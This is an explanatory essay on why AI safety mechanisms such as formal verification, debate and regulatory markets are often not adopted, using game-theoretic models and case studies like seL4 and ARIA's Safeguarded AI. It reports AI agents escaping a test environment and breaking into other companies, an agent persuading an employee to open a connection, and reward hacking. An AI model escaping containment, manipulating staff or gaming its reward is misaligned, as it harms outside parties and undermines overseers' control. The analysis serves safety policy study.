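# Why AI safety mechanisms that look good in theory are often not adopted

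## What counts as adoption, and four explanations for its absence

An AI safety mechanism is a technique, institution or rule meant to lower the chance that an AI system does serious harm. Researchers have proposed many of them, some backed by mathematical proofs or detailed economic arguments. Far fewer have changed the practices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

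Five proposals illustrate the gap. Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system satisfies a precisely written requirement, called its specification. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a regulatory market, in which government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses competing private regulators to achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy the services of one. Mandatory incident reporting requires developers to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong, which California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, calls a critical safety incident. Under compute escrow, a third party would hold a developer's chips, or the permission to run them, and release them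 when agreed conditions are met.

By December 2026, legislatures had written parts of some of these mechanisms into law, so it is more useful to ask how far each one got toward adoption, and in what form, than whether it failed.

### Levels of adoption

Health researchers had the same problem with treatments that worked in trials and then went unused. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, a scoping review, lists eight outcomes that Proctor and colleagues distinguished in 2011. In their scheme, adoption is only the intention or decision to use something, or the first step towards using it. Penetration is the share of eligible people it reaches, and sustainability is whether it lasts. *Embracing dynamic public health policy impacts in infectious diseases responses* distinguishes adoption, the decision to recommend a measure, from uptake, its actual use. By that definition, a hospital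 can adopt a checklist that its surgeons never use.

For AI safety mechanisms, five levels do similar work:

1. On paper: someone has published the proposal, or a legislature has passed a law that permits it and nobody has yet acted on the law.
2. In a pilot: a developer or government has tried it on a small scale, with no promise to continue.
3. In voluntary use: at least one developer applies it to real products and can stop at will.
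4. In routine or legally required use: developers apply it as a matter of course, or a law in force obliges them to.
5. Shown to change outcomes: there is evidence that harm fell, or that a dangerous decision went the other way, because of it.

A law requiring a mechanism, a pilot and routine use are easy to confuse, and each is evidence of something different. The law shows that legislators accepted the idea, but not whether companies comply, whether anyone checks, or whether the legal definitions cover the events that matter. A pilot shows that the mechanism can run, usually under favorable conditions and often with its inventors' help. Only routine use shows that it can withstand deadlines, staff turnover and budget pressure. These stages don't have to happen in order, since a legislature can require something that nobody has piloted.

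The levels also don't measure how much of the original idea survives adoption, which health researchers call fidelity. In AI safety, fidelity is commonly lost through adoption in reduced form, where a proposal goes into practice after someone has removed or weakened the part that was meant to make it work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. It is a safety framework, a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2023 version included a commitment to pause if the necessary safeguards were not ready in time. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026, after this kind of framework had moved from voluntary use to legal requirement,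 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, which was its policy's strongest clause. The commitment may always have been weaker than it looked, because a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise they had doubted the company would keep.

### The developer's decision

Alignment researchers often use a simple model in which a developer adopts a safety technique when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure can come from the company's leaders and staff, or from customers and governments. Inconvenience includes more than expense. A technique might require a programming language without machine-learning libraries, constant work with human labellers (which many researchers find tedious), or an independent team of testers whose objections can delay a launch.

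It helps to split the pressure in two. A developer adopts a mechanism if

L + P > T

where L is the private loss avoided, meaning the fall in the developer's own expected losses from accidents. P is outside pressure: whatever the developer would suffer for going without the mechanism even if no accident happened, such as fines, lost contracts or resignations. T is the safety tax, the extra money, delay or lost performance that comes with using it.

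Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the researcher Paul Christiano with the idea of a safety tax, which many writers call an "alignment tax". In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided it into lost performance, development cost and time to deployment. He gave rough figures for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Developing InstructGPT cost perhaps 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and could later produce a good model within three. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models over the internet can easily switch suppliers.

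The tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so here the safer product was also the better one. Developers need no pressure to adopt such methods, which *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls "alignment windfalls".

Most mechanisms fare worse. Suppose a hypothetical mechanism cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $100 million a year. It costs its developer $40 million a year, so society comes out at least $60 million ahead. But suppose only a tenth of the harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost sales, and the rest on strangers. Then L is $10 million. If P, the outside pressure, is $5 million, the developer compares a $15 million benefit with a $40 million cost and declines, without having miscalculated.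 It would adopt the mechanism if the cost fell below $15 million, courts made it bear more than 35% of the harm, or outside pressure exceeded $30 million.

### Cost and demand

The cost explanation attributes the result to T, and the demand explanation attributes it to L and P. They are hard to tell apart on paper, because the same $25 million shortfall can be described as a price that is too high or demand that is too weak. They differ on whether cost or demand has to change before developers change their behaviour.

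*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives several good reasons to expect L and P to be low in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for, and a company has little financial reason to guard against losses beyond those that would bankrupt it. The paper also asks why drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Its most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

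The market may still demand some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, each of which pays for the language model's mistakes. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not return the full value of its safety work. A legal minimum raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes. Demand for safety should be strongest for everyday errors, because customers notice them.

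The effect of pressure on a developer depends on who applies it as well as how strong it is. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* separates two cases. If the people applying pressure understand the risk, as safety staff who threaten to quit may do, the developer gets the most safety it can for whatever it is willing to give up. If the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, the developer will pick the measures that satisfy those people while giving up the least. More pressure can then increase adoption but hardly improve safety, which is one way mechanisms come to be adopted in reduced form.

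### Coordination

Part of the tax, which has been a fixed number so far, depends on what competitors do. Suppose that only $10 million of the invented $40 million is the cost of running the mechanism, and the other $30 million is business that moves to a rival without it. If both developers adopt, no business moves, and each pays $10 million for a benefit of $15 million. If only one adopts, it bears the full $40 million and loses $25 million overall. The hold-out gains $30 million of business, but suppose it also faces new pressure that costs it $28 million, because customers and regulators can now point to a competitor that has adopted the mechanism. The table shows each developer's yearly gain in millions of dollars, compared with neither adopting, with A's figure first.

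| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 5, 5 | −25, 2 |
| A does not adopt | 2, −25 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best to adopt if the other adopts (5 against 2) and to refrain if the other refrains (0 against −25). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both outcomes are stable, so two developers who would each prefer that both adopt can go on refraining indefinitely. According to Askell and colleagues, cooperation becomes rational when its expected value, given how likely the other side is to cooperate, is higher than that of defection. With these numbers, A must be about 89% sure that B will adopt before adopting makes sense.

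Without the $28 million of new pressure, the hold-out gains $30 million instead of $2 million, and refusing becomes more profitable whatever the other side does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of trust helps and only an enforceable rule works.

Sources disagree about which of the two games frontier developers are playing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes the harsher view in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the same dilemma but rejects it, arguing that racing raises risks for the racer too and makes rivals more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how either view could be right. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and once the leader gets ahead of a steadily improving level of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their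 profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. If it is high, restraint is the only one. At levels in between, either can be an equilibrium, as in the table. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their unreleased models can do.

The size of the risk to the developers themselves therefore matters. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players each earn 2 per round if both act unsafely and 1 if both act safely. They earn more over the whole race by both acting safely only if the maximum risk a player can build up exceeds about 13%. Below that point, they have no reason to coordinate on safety, so its absence reflects a lack of demand, even though it may look like a coordination failure.

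Developers describe their position as a coordination problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic (2026) gave a similar reason for revising its policy. It had put its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place alone and at reasonable cost, but it thought some of the stronger measures might be impossible without collective action. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same distinction when he proposed ways of slowing development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. Limits on the speed of progress were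 to wait for agreement among companies and governments.

This explanation deserves some suspicion, because a company that simply did not want to adopt a mechanism would also say "we would if they would." Williams and Freund suggest checking whether the company lobbies hard for rules that bind everyone, as it should if it believes collective action is the obstacle. They judged that Anthropic had done less of this than its own reasoning called for.

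### Errors in the theory

The remaining possibility is that developers are right to leave a mechanism alone. This can happen in two ways.

A mechanism may fail once its assumptions are relaxed. For example, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each must show that it achieves the outcomes government has set. If government cannot measure those outcomes, the regulators can compete on leniency.

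A mechanism may also work exactly as promised but solve a problem that practitioners do not have. A sound proof that a network still recognises a slightly altered photograph is of little use to a developer worried about a chatbot helping someone make a weapon. From the outside, this looks the same as weak demand, where practitioners fail to value something useful. Better incentives can correct weak demand, but they cannot make a mechanism fit a problem it was not built for.

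### What each explanation predicts

| Obstacle | Uptake should rise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | when the mechanism gets cheaper | developers ignore a cheap version |
| Demand | after a visible accident of the kind it addresses | the accident brings statements but no use |
| Coordination | under a rule that binds every developer | developers who could all gain from the rule fight it |
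| Theoretical error | in none of these cases | one of these changes brings a real fall in harm |

These tests are less precise than they appear. The relevant price is the mechanism's, not that of computing power (compute) in general, because cheaper compute also makes capability work cheaper. Jensen and colleagues write performance as p = B·X_p^β and safety, the odds of avoiding disaster, as s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where X_p and X_s are the compute spent on each and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Multiplying both amounts of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1.5, quadrupling both amounts cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by about 29%.

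Accidents are also hard to interpret. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the model-hosting firm Hugging Face. Altman was soon talking about the need to pace development. But Axios traces the momentum to a series of disclosures that began in April, and executives changing their tone does not yet mean that their companies are using any particular mechanism.

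A binding rule will raise uptake under almost any explanation, because a large enough fine increases P until the inequality favors adoption. The sign of a coordination problem is that developers want the rule, or that light penalties are enough to make them comply. In the example, each developer gains $5 million when both must adopt. If running the mechanism cost $20 million instead of $10 million, each would lose $5 million under the same rule and would have good reason to oppose it. Where the theory is wrong, a rule can still bring the mechanism into legally required use without it ever changing an outcome.

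More than one explanation can also be true at once, so a failed test of an explanation is weaker evidence than a passed one. If the invented running cost fell from $10 million to $1 million, a lone adopter would still face a tax of $31 million against a benefit of $15 million. Adoption would not follow, and an observer might wrongly conclude that cost was never an obstacle, when it was one of two.

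Five cases cannot prove a general law. These were chosen because the mechanisms were adopted less than the arguments for them would justify, so even if the cases all agreed, they could not show what makes mechanisms succeed. They are also not independent, because the same few companies made most of the decisions in the same political climate, and the shocks of 2026 affected all five at once.

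## Formal verification: proofs that a system is safe

Of the five proposals, formal verification has had the largest drop in the effort it requires. Proving a program correct used to take specialists years, but by late 2026 AI systems were writing proofs millions of lines long. If effort was the obstacle, use should now be rising, and for ordinary software it seems to be. Its use on AI models themselves has changed very little, mostly because of the limits on what a proof can establish.

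### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Consider a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
larger(a, b):
    if a ≥ b, return a
    otherwise, return b
```

The specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers might be that, for all a and b, the result is at least a and at least b. Testing cannot show that the program always meets this requirement, because two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, too many to check. A proof needs only two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is at least a and, by assumption, at least b. Otherwise b is greater than a, and the program returns b, which is at least as large as both.

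To let a computer check a proof, someone writes its steps in a language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects any step that doesn't. Nobody therefore has to trust the person or system that wrote the proof, which could be a student or a possibly dishonest AI.

The specification above is incomplete, though. A program that returns |a| + |b| also satisfies it, since that sum is never smaller than either number. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8, and a proof that it meets the specification would pass every check. To exclude this program, the specification must also require that the result equal a or b.

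The proof also rests on a model of the machine. For mathematical integers, |a| + |b| meets the first specification. On a real processor, a sum too large for 64 bits can wrap round to a negative number, and the guarantee then fails even though the proof is correct.

For this reason, the programmer Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. The proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do.

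The largest proof to date is an example of this division of labour. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later on four grounds: the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and several independent checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that one independently written kernel checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

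People could know that the theorem was true without reading 17 million lines. They only had to read the statement, a short definition that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted. The method works this well because mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis says.

### seL4, and where verified software is routine

The classic success in software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and lets programs communicate. Its designers finished proving it correct in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and covered 7,500 of the C lines, but not the assembly or the code that starts the machine. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years in total.

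A popular summary of seL4's verification compares 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof with 8,500 lines of code, which microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls "quite incorrect". The original 2009 paper by Gerwin Klein and colleagues did report that the proof took about 20 person-years, but 9 of those went into general tools and libraries and only 11 into seL4 itself. They expected the proof for a similar kernel to take about 6.

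Even so, verification took too much work for most software. Verifying 7,500 lines took 25 person-years, or 300 lines per person-year. At that rate, a program of 30 million lines, roughly the size of a modern web browser, would take 100,000 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size.

The money bought unusually strong guarantees. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe extending the first result by proving that the binary code the processor runs correctly implements the C, and that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now reports 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009. It also describes seL4 as two to ten times faster than comparable systems, which is the project's own figure but suggests that verification need not make a system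 slower. Nearly all of the safety tax falls on development, and it recurs because the team accepts no change to the code until the proofs have been rechecked.

In a programme called HACMS, the US defence research agency DARPA had attackers try to break into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks. The seL4 project also cites a study of C compilers, the programs that turn C into machine code. The study used about six CPU-years to generate random test programs and found errors in the central stages of every compiler tested except CompCert, which has a proof of correctness.

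Verified software has been in routine use for years in a few places. Engineers used formal proof for the control software of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Google's Chrome browser relies on cryptographic arithmetic code that comes with proofs of correctness. Amazon's cloud business verifies Cedar, a language customers use to write rules about who may access their data. According to the Lean website, the engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then test the production code against the model by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

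In each of these cases, the verified part is small and changes slowly. People had a precise definition of correct behaviour before they began the proof, since cryptographers have equations and railways have rules to keep two trains off the same stretch of track. A single flaw could kill people or expose millions of customers at once, and the organisation that pays for the proof would bear much of the loss.

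Most software has none of these features. The usual explanations are that verification is too expensive or that a website doesn't need to be as safe as an airplane. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne (2019) found these partly true but thought they didn't explain very much. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons verification isn't used more. Some languages lack the necessary tools (old ones like COBOL may not have a mathematically precise definition), using the tools is costly, and people may not adopt verified code once it exists. Cheaper proofs would directly remove only the second obstacle.

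### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, so the same idea should apply. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. In verification research, this function is most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Researchers most often prove a property called local robustness. A network that labels a photograph x "stop sign" is robust at x if it gives the same label to every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most some small number ε. There are far too many such images to test individually, so a proof has to cover them all together.

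A very small network shows why this is hard. Let it take one number x between −1 and 1 and compute

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to bound each part separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two parts can't both be large at once.

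An exact method splits the problem into two cases. When x is positive, the second part is zero and y = x. When x is negative, the first part is zero and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the claim. But each ReLU that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them has up to 2^n cases.

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this difficulty is inherent in the problem, by proving that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a simple property is NP-complete. Running the network quickly confirms whether a given input violates the property, but finding such an input is as hard as the hardest problems whose answers can be checked quickly. Their proof takes a logic puzzle, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and builds a network that has a violating input exactly when the puzzle has a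 solution. A fast method for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier. Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Better bounding methods have since handled much larger networks. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held yearly since 2020, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), though most of the competition's networks are far smaller. Its 2023 round included transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with two or three layers and fewer than 100,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

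Specifying what to prove may be a bigger problem than size. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and engineers can say in those terms what the networks must never advise. A language model's input is text, and nobody has a comparable description of the texts it should refuse to answer. Local robustness doesn't carry over well to language models either. A barely visible change to a photograph should never alter its label, but adding the word "not" to a request should often alter the reply.

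### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to seek proofs about the network's effects instead of the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings behave and how its actions change them. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

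Take an AI system that controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would contain the power lines, their capacities and the likely swings in demand. The specification could limit the added risk of a blackout:

P(blackout | AI acts) − P(blackout | AI does nothing) ≤ δ

with δ set at, say, one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every model in a set of plausible ones, since nobody knows exactly how demand will behave.

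The AI system can often supply a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check, so the verifier doesn't have to search for a proof. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If it falls at every step and can't go below zero, the system must settle down, and a checker can confirm this without simulating every possible future. Researchers now train neural networks to find these functions when doing so by hand is impractical.

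A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Let η be the chance that reality behaves in a way none of the models allows for, such as an unmodeled cyberattack. We can then conclude only that the added risk is at most δ + η. If δ is one in a million and η is 1%, this bound is 1.0001%, and proving a δ a thousand times smaller would hardly change it.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that worry people most are in the physical world. Proving that an AI system will never design a dangerous virus would require a model that predicts what an arbitrary new molecule does inside a human body, which is far beyond current biology. It would also require more detailed data about the starting state of the world than anyone can collect. In the terms used above, η would be so large that the proof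 would be worth little.

The proposal's supporters have a reasonable answer for some cases. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include only as much detail as the specification needs, and to err on the side of caution where possible. For example, engineers can prove that a factory robot will not hit anyone without predicting where people will walk. They can assume that a person might move in any direction at up to some maximum speed, and prove that the robot always stops in time.

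However, a more pessimistic model permits the AI system to do less. A robot that assumes the worst about people is slow but still useful, whereas an AI system for drug discovery that assumes the worst about every untested molecule can't propose any.

Another answer is to have AI build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model of their surroundings that can be formally analyzed, and correct it when events depart from the specification. Its evidence consists of separate results, such as world models whose errors researchers can measure. But agents need data to learn such a model, and the disasters of greatest concern have rarely or never happened.

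Even if the model is perfect, the specification is hard to write, because someone has to choose δ and decide whether a small risk to many people outweighs a larger risk to a few. Supporters of the approach accept that this is partly a political question. A grid operator can answer it for blackouts because regulators and engineers have argued about acceptable blackout rates for decades. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant to hundreds of millions of people would have to answer it for every kind of harm a conversation can cause.

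So the reply to Dickson succeeds for AI systems that do a narrow job in a well-understood environment, but it doesn't cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers mainly sell.

### ARIA's programme

The most serious attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024, directed by David Dalrymple, and had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems that could use them, and applications. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams across the UK won places in the applications strand.

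The plan had a political aim as well as a technical one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann recalls that the original was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers". Users would then receive only outputs that had passed a check against a world model and a specification, and would not talk to the powerful model directly.

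ARIA cut the machine-learning strand first. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to pay for would probably soon exist anyway. Applications for the strand's second phase were about to close, and he thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of them. ARIA cancelled the selection and moved the strand's £18 million to the mathematical tools.

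According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, the agency then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy and supply chains, though existing projects would run to completion. It is instead funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

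ARIA's reasons for the change help explain why gatekeepers went unused. The programme had thought developers might keep the riskiest models from the public, which would have made gatekeepers an attractive way to get the benefits of those models. Instead, developers released such models to the public. A company that adopted gatekeepers now would have to withdraw a product it already sells while its rivals kept selling theirs. Ammann also judged that international agreement on gatekeepers had become unlikely to be reached in time.

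There was little demand for the gatekeeper, and it needed coordination that nobody could supply. Neither obstacle concerns the effort a proof takes. Dickson also doubted whether the gatekeeper could work. The remaining part of the programme is a set of tools for verifying software and control systems. These may well be valuable, but the programme no longer relies on the rule that was supposed to reduce the risk from powerful AI, so if it succeeds, only a reduced version of the original idea will have been adopted.

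### What cheaper proofs have changed

Ordinary software is a better test of the cost explanation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem on 123 widely used open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that verification had previously been too expensive for almost everyone. The proofs total 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

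The researchers needed almost no extra work to get their specifications, because the libraries already came with fuzzing tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically turned each test into a theorem that the program does not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then proved the theorem about the compiled program, so that the result did not depend on the compiler. It also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents.

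This is a real benefit, but it comes from a modest specification, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. To prove more, the team needed a fuller description of correct behaviour, which it had for zlib, a compression method with a published standard. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version follows that standard, but few programs come with one.

Google DeepMind took on a harder property in November. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million lines and reports that the proof covers only a small test program for one-to-one messaging,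 not Signal's whole library.

Both projects are pilots by AI companies, which have an interest in showing what their models can do. It is harder to tell whether other people use verified software more than they used to. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, cites a large rise in searches for formal verification over two years and Signal Shot, a separate effort to verify Signal from end to end. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) finds formal methods gaining ground in security audits, which are the firm's own line of business. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. More searches and more lines of proof do not show that a hospital or a bank runs safer software than it did in 2024.

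The need for proofs has also grown. Gavran's first explanation for the new interest is that AI agents now write programs that nobody fully understands, so engineers need some other reason to trust them. Keles adds the rising threat of cyberattack. For a developer, the private loss that a proof avoids went up while the safety tax came down. The rise in use therefore fits an explanation based on demand nearly as well as one based on cost.

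Whether the proofs are kept up to date will be a better test of adoption than the first round of proofs. A proof about a compiled program covers only that version, and libraries change often. The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date since 2009. If the maintainers of the 123 libraries, many of them probably volunteers, require a new proof for each release, verification will have moved from a pilot to routine use. If they accept the fixes but let the proofs lapse, they will have used AI as an excellent way to find bugs, but verification won't have become routine.

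The second outcome would be useful on its own, and one frontier developer has used the method this way on its own code. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had a Claude model describe the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in formal languages. A couple of short prompts yielded 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this but point out that it does not establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the scarce skill becomes deciding what to prove and how to model it. They work for a company that sells that skill, but Ammann, a funder, similarly says that trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit.

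### The model, or the code around it

The Agent SDK, the open-source libraries and Signal are software that surrounds a model. None of these projects proves anything about what a language model will say or do, and no frontier developer has published a proof that one of its production models satisfies a safety specification.

Researchers have done this for toy models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They shortened the proofs by using interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks. The proofs were possible largely because the task has a clear specification, the same one as the program at the start of this section. Gross and Agrawal also worked on Anthropic's library project,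 where the specifications were equally clear.

The evidence does not show that frontier developers have been offered easily produced proofs and refused them. AI has mainly reduced the human labour of writing proofs, which was nearly all the work of verifying seL4. Checking a large neural network is limited by computation instead, because the number of cases explodes however little human labour is needed. Trained certificates might avoid this problem for a network that controls a power grid, but for a language model, someone would first have to specify a property to certify.

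Even with unlimited computation, a developer could prove only those true statements about its model that it could write down precisely. It could prove, for example, that the model never outputs any word on a particular list, but a simple filter already ensures that. Nobody has defined "helping someone build a weapon" in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, so the developer could not prove that its model never does so. A specification could require another AI system to classify every answer as safe, but the proof would then show only that the answers receive this classification, which can be wrong.

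Cost is at most a secondary reason that developers don't pursue proofs about general-purpose models. They are mostly right not to, since the proofs they could obtain concern properties that matter little, and nobody can yet formally state the properties they would want to prove. A law that required "formal verification" of frontier models would probably lead developers to prove whatever was easiest to specify.

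Code around a model can still matter a great deal for safety. The barriers that confine an agent to a closed test environment, like the one that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, are ordinary software, and their specification can be short: the agent may read these files, contact these addresses and do nothing else. seL4 already guarantees something close to this for the programs that run on it, and ARIA is now funding work on containing agents. Such a proof would not cover a connection that the operators deliberately left open, or an employee whom the agent persuaded to open one.

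## Debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them

Debate needs a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who can recognise the right answer once the two debaters have made the question simple enough. Unlike a proof, it does not need a written specification.

### Why a judge needs help

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a judge rates highly. When the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones, training rewards answers that only look good, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems on work that is too hard for the supervisor to check.

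*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does a social science research project. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics about different subgroups and write its paper about the most surprising one. Someone who read only the finished paper would be unlikely to notice.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems on such tasks with a game:

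1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both agents to win more often.

After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer, because an agent that has learned to expect a challenge should already give an answer it can defend.

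"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, and the agents never list everything that matters, such as beaches and average temperatures. An agent that suddenly switches to Hawaii loses. The judge therefore sees a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both agents argue as well as they can, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better.

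The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, and a single contradiction is enough to refute it. If the claim holds, telling the truth should be an agent's best strategy for winning. Irving and colleagues said that experiments would have to determine whether it holds in any particular setting.

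### What the complexity result proves

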